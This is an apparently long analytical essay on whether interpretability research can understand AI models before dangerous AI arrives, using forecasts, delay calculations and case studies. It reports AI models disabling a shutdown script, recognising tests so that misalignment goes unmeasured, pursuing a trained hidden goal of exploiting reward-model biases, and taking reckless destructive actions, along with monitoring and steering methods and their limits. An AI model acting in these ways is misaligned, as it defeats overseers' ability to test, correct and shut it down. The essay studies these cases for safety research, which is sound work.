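In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and Legg's version is at the less demanding end. Two days later, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI improving AI would produce something better than any human expert before 2029. Some of the gap between the two forecasts arises because they concern different events. If the forecasts are right, interpretability research has between one and about thirteen years from the end of 2026 to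 produce useful understanding.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as doctors use an MRI scanner. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Taken at face value, his dates put reliable diagnosis three to nine years after the earliest AI of that kind. Measured against Erdil's date of 2040, it would arrive at least five years early.

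Anthropic had set itself a faster goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei did not think the race was all or nothing, because each advance lets developers see a little more inside their models. A tool that finds a third of a model's faults in 2027 would be worth having even if the scanner did not arrive until 2033.

Amodei has since become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. In the same month, Olson (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* Amodei's admission that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

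### How much would arrive in time

A rough calculation shows what delays of decades mean for a deadline of years. Suppose that the time from a finding to its use has a median of 17 years. (The newborn-care study measured how far back chains of citations led, so this borrows its figure for a slightly different purpose.) Suppose also that the delays follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step doubles the delay, and that about two thirds of them fall between half the median and twice the median, or 8.5 and 34 years. The share of the benefits that arrive within t years is then

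share = Φ(log₂(t/17))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For five years, log₂(5/17) is about −1.77, and about 4 per cent of the curve lies below that point.

If everything went five times faster, the median would fall from 17 years to 3.4. But that time also includes waiting for somebody to see a use for a finding, build a tool and persuade other people to adopt it. If research takes half of the 17 years and only the research speeds up, the median would be 8.5/5 + 8.5 = 10.2 years.

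| Assumption | Median delay | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 17 years | 0.6% | 4% | 43% |
| Research five times faster, adoption unchanged | 10.2 years | 4% | 15% | 71% |
| Everything five times faster | 3.4 years | 43% | 71% | 98% |

These are shares of the benefits that eventually arrive, and much research never produces any. If benefits arrive at the historical pace, someone who expects dangerous AI in three years should expect almost none by then from unforeseen uses of today's findings. Someone who shares Erdil's median estimate can hope for a fair part of those benefits.

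The short-term figures depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. If every unused finding instead has the same chance of being put to use each year, some are used at once. With the median still at 17 years, 12 per cent of the benefits then arrive within three years and 18 per cent within five. The 15-year figure hardly changes, at 46 per cent. Interpretability may be closer to this case than medicine is, because a new way of inspecting a model needs no factory or patient trials. Some interpretability findings are also several years old, so part of the delay has already passed.

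### What AI can speed up

AI already does a good deal of research. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Claude did none of this work fully autonomously, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the test's maximum fifteen months later.

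Interpretability researchers already use AI systems to label features, which would take people far too long by hand. A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* thinks that full understanding could still come in time, partly because AI may do much of the work. The commenter calls a line of research "promising" if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if it looks very limited now. Present work could also help automated research later, for example by producing good measures of success for the AI systems doing the research to aim at.

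Mathematics shows how large the speed-up can be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

A proof is an unusually good task for AI, though, because a computer can often check every step, and a correct proof solves the problem whether or not anybody finds a use for the answer. An explanation of a neural network has no such test. Researchers can at least check its predictions within minutes, so interpretability is easier to automate than most laboratory science. But exploratory research also requires someone to decide what is worth looking at. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude with human researchers in choosing the next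 step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score on this task, which many people would call a matter of taste, rose quickly, from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

Adoption is harder to speed up than research. Even if research took no time, the median delay in the example would still be 8.5 years, because adoption takes up the other half of the wait. Shipyards kept cutting square hatches for thirty years after Inglis published the reason not to, and faster research would not have shortened that delay. AI companies may do better, because the people who develop an interpretability tool often work for the company that would use it. Anthropic's researchers used steering to help check one of their own models before its release. But a company can still decide that a tool is too slow or too expensive, or that using it would let a competitor catch up.

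### AI development speeds up too

AI labour may speed up interpretability research, but it also speeds up the development of the models that interpretability has to keep up with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this second effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

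The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Factors other than AI labour also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier speed-up of 90 per cent to April 2024, around when developers turned to models trained to reason at length. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

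Premise 4 therefore depends on how much interpretability speeds up compared with everything else. Suppose dangerous AI was 15 years away at the old pace, so 43 per cent of the benefits would have come in time. If AI development, interpretability and adoption all go five times faster, dangerous AI is three years away and the share is still 43 per cent. If only adoption stays at its old pace, the share falls to 4 per cent.

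Interpretability might gain more from AI labour than AI development does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that researchers working five times as fast would only double the overall rate of AI progress. One likely reason is that training and testing large models takes computing power as well as labour. Similarly, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, but by Kwa's (2026) calculation this implies only that coding tools have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. Many parts of interpretability need little computing power, as Amodei points out, so a shortage of it may slow them later than it slows AI development.

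However, developers decide where the labour goes. Soni reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Even if the true share is twice as large, most of the new research capacity goes to capabilities work.

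The remaining option is to slow the race. In 2025 Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use for interpretability research. In 2026 he proposed that companies, and eventually governments, limit the pace directly. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Extra time helps more when research is moving faster. In the table, moving the deadline from three years to five adds about 3 percentage points at the historical pace, but 28 points if everything runs five times faster. Someone who expects AI to greatly speed up interpretability research therefore has more reason to want a delay.

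Amodei did not see the point of a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying them for these dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, some knowledge of AI systems goes out of date within three years, so a finding can arrive in time and still not apply to the systems then in use.

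### What carries over

Interpretability research has already had to adapt to one large change in the networks it studies. Until about 2020, researchers mostly studied networks that recognise images. They found neurons for recognisable things and could see how some of them were connected, such as how wheels below a car helped activate a neuron that responded to cars. When Amodei, Olah and their colleagues founded Anthropic and turned to language models, they found some readable neurons there as well, but superposition seemed to scramble the great majority. The belief that networks contain meaningful parts carried over to language models, but the method of reading those parts one neuron at a time mostly did not. Amodei says this problem held up progress until researchers borrowed sparse autoencoders from signal processing.

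An explanation of one model's behaviour can also fail to apply to another model of the same generation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script on its computer, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers told it that the shutdown did, it always complied. The research group Palisade then tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's coding models, which occasionally still resisted. The DeepMind team says in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it could not investigate further because OpenAI does not release those models' weights. The team had explained Gemini's behaviour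 by reading its reasoning and changing its prompt, without examining its internals, but an internal explanation could be just as specific to one model.

Studies of how networks represent things give better evidence that understanding carries over to later systems. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different designs, sizes, training data and even types of input learn similar representations. The better a language model performs, the more its internal representations resemble those of models trained on images. Some studies find matches even between single neurons. This supports Olah's hope that the same features recur everywhere, though Simon and colleagues warn that nobody knows how widely the similarity holds. They cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues finding that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

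Even strong similarity would not let researchers copy their tools from one model to another. Suppose that one network represents Texas as the vector (1, 0) and California as (0, 1), while a second represents Texas as (0, 1) and California as (−1, 0). The angle between the two states is the same in both, so the networks look identical when researchers compare only angles. But adding the first network's Texas vector, (1, 0), to the second network would leave Texas unchanged and weaken California. Knowing from the first network that a Texas feature probably exists in the second saves researchers some work, but they still have to find it. Doing this for every feature would take a lot of work. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more.

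An explanation may not cover even one whole model. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asks whether researchers might end up with a separate explanation for each small range of inputs and none that holds for all inputs. If so, users could make an explanation obsolete by asking the model new kinds of questions.

### Knowing why a method works

Gao prefers understanding to quick fixes because people who know why a safety method works can tell when it will fail. That knowledge is useful even if the method itself is dropped. Google DeepMind's team gives an example of this, though for another purpose. A lie detector might score perfectly on a set of test cases because it picks up a model's explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". A developer who knows only the score will trust the detector on the next model, but one who knows how it works will see that it would miss a model that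 deceives people without such admissions.

With the warning, the developer knows what to check in the new model, but someone still has to look inside that model and recognise what is there. This could be much harder in future models, which may reason in vectors that nobody can read directly, whereas today's language models often write out their reasoning in words. The DeepMind team considers deception in such future models an extremely important problem, but finds it hard to study productively before knowing what the models will be like.

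The team also thinks that much of what mechanistic interpretability researchers do transfers poorly, and that people who expect very different systems should favour topics that have stayed relevant for years across architectures, such as superposition. It distrusts most work on very small models, because their quirks may not appear in large ones. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* suggests that researchers who study a model very different from the systems that will matter mostly learn which methods work, and that few of their discoveries about the model itself are directly useful. For example, researchers could still run sparse autoencoders on the largest models, but they had to find the features afresh.

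Gao is more optimistic about small models, and thinks a fully understood version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an understandable GPT-2, because they might find motifs that recur as models grow. Fracture toughness and the best training step size support this hope, because both carry over from small cases to large ones. But each is a single measurable number, and researchers have not yet found one like it for deception. Superposition has stayed relevant for years, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. It has lasted partly because nobody has settled it, and Cammarata now suspects that the field misunderstood it from the start.

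Premise 4 requires understanding to arrive in time and to apply to later systems, but a later AGI makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If AGI arrives soon, the DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, so today's findings should apply to them, but there will be little time to use those findings. If it arrives in 2040, there will be more time, but the systems may have changed too much for the findings to apply. Suppose that 80 per cent of findings still apply after three years and 40 per cent after fifteen. At the historical pace, the share of benefits that are both timely and applicable is about 0.5 per cent after three years (0.006 × 0.8) and 17 per cent after fifteen (0.43 × 0.4). At five times that pace, the shares are 34 and 39 per cent.

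The last pair is probably too favorable to the short deadline. It rests on the assumption that models would change no more in three years of accelerated research than in three ordinary years, but AI systems working at five times the old pace could work through fifteen years' worth of new designs in that time.

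## What interpretability has delivered, and how much of it was foreseen

Some interpretability findings are already in use, so the field's record provides a test of premise 3, the claim that this research yields real understanding of neural networks. One reader of Nanda's 2022 list, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, commented that the whole field is a test of it. Comparing the list with later work also shows how many of the uses were unexpected, which bears on premise 2.

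Two of the 19 entries, "Force-multiplier on alignment research" and "Epistemic learned helplessness", are so broad that uses match them too easily. If a use matches only one of these, that is weak evidence that anybody foresaw it.

### Sparse autoencoders

After a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has split the activity h at one point in a network into features f₁, f₂ and so on, it rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Training tries to make this quantity small:

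|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped to express any activity inside a model as a short list of readable concepts, which would have made most other interpretability work easier.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses a good deal of information when it reconstructs a model's activity. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's own activity with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

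Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent the first half of 2024 trying to reduce errors of this kind. Nanda recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little from this work. Smaller errors were better, but nobody knew how small they had to be for the features to be useful.

The team then tried SAEs on practical tasks, including recognising harmful requests from users. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight and flags the request if the sum is high enough. The team expected a probe built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar requests because it would pick up fewer accidental patterns. This expectation was mostly wrong. A probe that used about 20 features handled familiar kinds of request well, but on new kinds it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe, which remained nearly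 perfect.

SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers removed some knowledge of biology by suppressing the relevant features, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method.

SAEs were much better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers found features that indicate whether a model can recall any facts about a particular person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make a model refuse questions it was able to answer, or invent facts about people when it had none to recall. Nanda calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses, but says that simpler tools beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This makes sense because a probe, one of those simpler tools, can be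 trained on all of the model's activity, including what the SAE discards. Training a probe requires labelled examples, though, which researchers can't collect without knowing the concept.

So far, SAEs have been useful as a search tool, but they have not given researchers the complete and reliable breakdown they hoped for.

### A model with a hidden goal

The model that added chocolate to recipes came from a test of this sort of search. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained the model to exploit reward models' biases, and in 2025 they gave it to four teams without telling them about the goal or the training. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and search its training data worked out the goal, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

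The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the winning teams also had the training data, some of which described the reward models' biases outright. A developer worried about a real model's motives is unlikely to find a document that explains them.

Nanda had listed this use as "auditing for deception" and foreseen that partial understanding might be enough. He wrote that finding deception requires much less than a full audit of a model, and might take only the ability to look at random parts of the model and identify features and circuits. He saw it as a plan in case interpretability proved harder than hoped.

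### The tests that Claude recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate fell to 0 per cent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. These features were active when researchers showed the model emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

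The researchers used steering to suppress this recognition. One way to find the right direction is to record the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtract:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

If the model's activity is (3, 1) when it is being tested and (1, 1) when it is not, then the difference, v, is (2, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both cases, which leaves only the difference between being tested and not being tested. The researchers then subtracted this direction from the model's activity during the usual tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the effects in staged scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior and in longer conversations with an auditor.

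With steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8 per cent. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to distrust the earlier result of zero. The 8 per cent figure is still not a good estimate of how the model behaves with real users, because the scenarios were unusual and steering can disturb a model in other ways.

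This success required very little understanding of how the model works. Nanda attributes it to "incredibly stupid methods", and dismisses the field's older goal of near-complete reverse engineering as useless by comparison. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the researchers steered with SAE features as well as with contrasting prompts. SAEs had also helped to show that features related to tests became more active during training. But SAEs were no better than the simple subtraction at suppressing those features, which fits the record of SAEs elsewhere.

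None of the 19 entries on Nanda's list mentions making a model less aware of being tested. The list includes inspecting a finished model for misalignment, whereas here researchers changed the model's internal activity so that an ordinary test would work again. Checking a model before release was already on the list as a purpose, so only the details of this use were unforeseen. There was little reason to foresee them in 2022, because models could not yet recognise tests well enough to cause the problem.

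### Misalignment found by accident

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits, and trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the code alone could not explain it.

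This is a good example of a surprise from exploratory research, but it came from studying behaviour, and researchers used interpretability afterwards to explain it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare the model's activity before and after training on bad code. Several features that had become more active seemed to represent kinds of character, or "personas". The most important one, which they called a toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to a normal model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate such characters, and the training made it imitate them more.

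The OpenAI researchers also restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. This is useful, but a developer could have tried it without knowing about the persona. Helena Casademunt and colleagues found a repair that does depend on understanding a model's internals. They identified directions in a model's activity that represent unwanted concepts, and removed them while training the model on the insecure code. This cut misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data.

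Nobody had listed emergent misalignment in 2022, and it came as a surprise, but researchers then applied interpretability to it in roughly the ways people had expected. Those uses were on Nanda's list, which has one entry on looking inside models for evidence of theorised dangers and another on intervening during training when something looks wrong.

### Cheaper tuning from the theory of wide networks

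The most valuable practical result in the science of neural networks may have come from outside interpretability research. A theory of very wide networks explains why the best training step size falls as a network gets wider. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. With common training methods, one step changes every weight by about η, the step size, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the sum changes by about nη. With 1,000 inputs and a step size of 0.001, the change is about 1. With 4,000 inputs it is about 4, which may be enough to wreck training, so the step size should be a quarter as large.

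Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out such rules for every part of a network and called the result maximal update parametrisation (μP). They tuned a model with 40 million weights, transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for that size. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once.

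This supports premise 1, since a rather abstract theory saved a lot of money. It gives little support to premise 3, because μP explains how training changes with model size, not what a trained network is computing. The benefit is also a gain in capabilities, as with the H3 language-model design, which drew on the discovery of induction heads.

In the second entry on his list, Nanda hopes for laws of how systems change with scale, but he wants them for predicting future models rather than training them cheaply. Yang and his colleagues had also published an early version of their method before Nanda wrote the list, so we can't use the list to test whether anyone foresaw the method.

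### Learning from what models know

Another entry on the list, "Microscope AI", is a proposal to train a system to do a complex task, work out how the system does it, and then have people do the task themselves. Nanda's discussion group ranked it 17th out of 19. A reader later said it was surprising that the list left out extracting scientific knowledge from models. Nanda replied that "Microscope AI" covered it, and the reader answered that this undersold the idea.

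Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated positions where it preferred one plan from positions where it preferred another. They kept the directions that they could teach to another network and that rarely appeared in human games, then turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. All four solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves. The sample was small and some of the improvement could have come from practice, but the experiment suggests that people can learn something from a network that plays better than they do.

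In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported on a model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments from blood. They found that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments, which Goodfire describes as a new class of marker for the disease. They could identify this signal without understanding the rest of the model. The marker has to hold up in much larger groups of patients before doctors can rely on it.

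Some people therefore foresaw reading knowledge out of a model, though few rated the idea highly. The expected benefit has changed more than the method. "Microscope AI" was meant to make deploying AI agents unnecessary. The results may help chess players and patients, but companies still deploy agents.

### An explanation that did not require looking inside

Google DeepMind's investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled its shutdown script is a counterexample. This was exactly the situation in Nanda's first entry, which describes analysing a model to see why it gives misaligned answers, and an interpretability team was available to do the analysis.

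The team started with the least demanding methods, because inspecting the internals of such a large model takes a lot of resources. It got its answer by reading the model's written reasoning and clarifying the model's instructions, so it did not go on to inspect the internals.

A success for interpretability counts for more when simpler methods would have failed. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly meets this standard. Anyone reading the transcripts could see that the model often mentioned being tested, but the researchers used its internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests. It is harder to tell whether the hidden-goal contest meets the standard, because searching the training data might have been enough to find the goal.

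Written reasoning is also less reliable when a model is concealing something than it was in the Gemini case. The model that favored chocolate did not disclose its motives when people asked. The Gemini team could test its explanation by changing the prompt, but researchers can run such a test only once they have a plausible explanation.

### What developers do with it in 2026

Looking inside models has since become a routine part of Anthropic's safety testing. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in limited form in April 2026, Anthropic monitored internal activity across many training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this work, describes an SAE trained on activity about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". People cannot read every transcript, so it is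 sensible to use the SAE to find those in which such features are unusually active.

Later models gave more specific results. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic reports that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This could change how developers correct the behavior. A model that doesn't represent an action as wrong might need to be taught the rule, but more teaching of the same kind may not help if the model already represents the action as wrong and takes it anyway. The conclusion depends on the features being labeled correctly, though, and "awareness" may overstate what a pattern of activity shows.

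Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, which is a warning about testing in general. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching closely. A developer who looked only at behaviour might have missed it.

Another use was not on Nanda's list. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which lists steering vectors among the methods for making the model less effective at helping people build competing frontier models. Users would not see this happening. Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03 per cent. Ready, who runs a small software business, objects that a customer who gets a bad answer can no longer tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic had deliberately weakened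 it. Anthropic argues that the restriction avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules. Whether this unforeseen use counts as a benefit depends on which of them is right.

Interpretability has had less visible influence on the largest judgement in these documents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company raised it because of a series of incidents in which models had behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity tests, not because of anything researchers had found inside the models.

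Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fuller argument. It rests on claims including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher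 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. They judged the argument as a whole and did not assess SAEs or steering separately. Still, if interpretability could already show that a model has no dangerous motives, the case for low risk would not have to depend on the model's limited abilities, an argument that weakens as models become more capable.

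### Partial understanding and foreseen uses

These cases support a limited version of premise 3. Researchers have learned true and useful things about particular models while only partly understanding them. They could suppress a model's ability to recognise tests without knowing how it recognises them, and find a persona feature without explaining the millions of other features.

Partial understanding is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. A single feature can show that something is wrong with a model, but a developer who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Most of the successes involve finding problems, while METR's complaint is about ruling them out. A defender of more ambitious research can fairly reply that this is the reason to want fuller understanding, though the record so far does not show that anyone can get it.

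Premise 2 gets less support. People had described most of these kinds of use by 2022, and the surprises were mainly in the details, such as which problem would come up and how crude a tool would solve it. The uses may match those descriptions partly because researchers read lists like Nanda's and worked on what was there. The period is also short, and the least foreseeable uses of today's findings may be decades away.

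A handful of well-known cases also cannot give a rate of return. To estimate one, somebody would have to follow every interpretability project begun in a given year, as Aslan and colleagues did with medical grants. Google DeepMind's account of its disappointing year with SAEs is valuable partly because researchers seldom publish their failures in such detail.

| Case | What came of it | On the 2022 list? | Role of internal understanding |
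|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Good for discovery, weak for detecting or removing known concepts | Discovery only in general terms | Partial |
| Hidden-goal audit | Three of four teams found the goal | Yes | Partial, alongside training data |
| Test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 | Measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8% | Purpose yes, method no | Very little needed |
| Emergent misalignment | Persona features, and a repair during training | Uses yes, phenomenon no | Partial |
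| μP | Settings carry over from small models to large ones | No, but it predates the list | Theory of training, not of a trained model |
| Knowledge from models | Chess concepts and a possible Alzheimer's marker | Yes, for another purpose | Partial |
| Hidden limits on Fable 5 | Less help for people building rival models | No | Very little needed |
| Gemini and shutdown | Confusion explained the apparent resistance | Yes | None |

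## Unforeseen benefits that make AI more capable or less safe

Some practical gains from understanding neural networks, such as μP's reduction in the compute needed for tuning, have made AI more capable without obviously making it safer. Premise 5 is that the benefits will nonetheless favour safety on balance. A well-known piece of evidence against this premise is safety research at Anthropic that helped other researchers design a new kind of language model.

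### Induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it there.

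Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together:

1. At every token, the first head copies in information about the token before it. The activity at "sat" therefore includes the fact that "cat" came just before.
2. At the final "cat", the second head, which is the induction head proper, searches for a token that followed "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability of "sat".

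After the model writes "sat", the same steps produce "on" and then each following word up to "mat". The heads also continue sequences of random tokens, so they are applying a rule rather than recalling a familiar phrase.

This simple rule may explain much of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues found that the ability appeared abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they disabled the heads in small models, most of the ability disappeared. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

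The researchers had safety reasons for the work. In-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text, and dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly in training. But one of their experiments was already a small piece of engineering. Single-layer models cannot normally form induction heads. When the researchers changed the design to let each head mix in information from the previous token, these models learned from context too.

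### From induction heads to H3

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length n. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

Here uᵢ is the new input, xᵢ is the summary, and A and B are tables of numbers. The work of a state-space model grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of tokens. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies that work by about 13, compared with 100 for attention.

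In 2022, state-space models were still worse at language than transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to investigate why. In the induction-head test, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it read a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and had to answer "2". They chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such skills account for most in-context learning. Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 to pass the tests.

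| Test | Chance | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86% | 78% | 99.8% | 100% |

H3 combines a short memory of recent tokens with a long memory that lasts for the whole text, and multiplies signals to compare tokens. In the example, it can store the "2" because "a" came just before it, and release it when "a" appears again.

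The improvement carried over to ordinary web text, where the usual measure is perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older designs and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, and a larger hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

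Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for H3's results. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces as well, it scored 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid. They also took associative recall from a 2016 paper, written years before anyone described induction heads.

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention in language modelling. H3's memory follows the same fixed rule whatever the input, while in Mamba, a later design, the input affects what is kept. Some companies have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Researchers also kept studying how well efficient models recall earlier text, and *Zoology* (2023) cites both H3 and the work on induction heads. H3 therefore contributed to a continuing line of research, but it did not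 itself replace the transformer.

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a warning but said it was unlikely to bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter knew of no interpretability-inspired design that had produced a real advance in capabilities, especially one that lasted as models grew. The commenter added that few advances of any kind last, but that one that did could have a very large effect. A short record without major harm is therefore only weak evidence that the next finding will be harmless.

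### Exploratory work and work on values

Another commenter on the post argued that research on induction heads had contributed to capabilities because Anthropic's researchers were exploring transformers in general. The commenter reasoned that capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, so a broad search mostly turns up ways to improve capabilities. A group called Team Shard had instead studied models' values, meaning the outcomes their behavior is in effect directed toward, and this led to an early form of steering. The commenter advised researchers to study values or something else directly relevant to alignment, and to report only results that bear on it.

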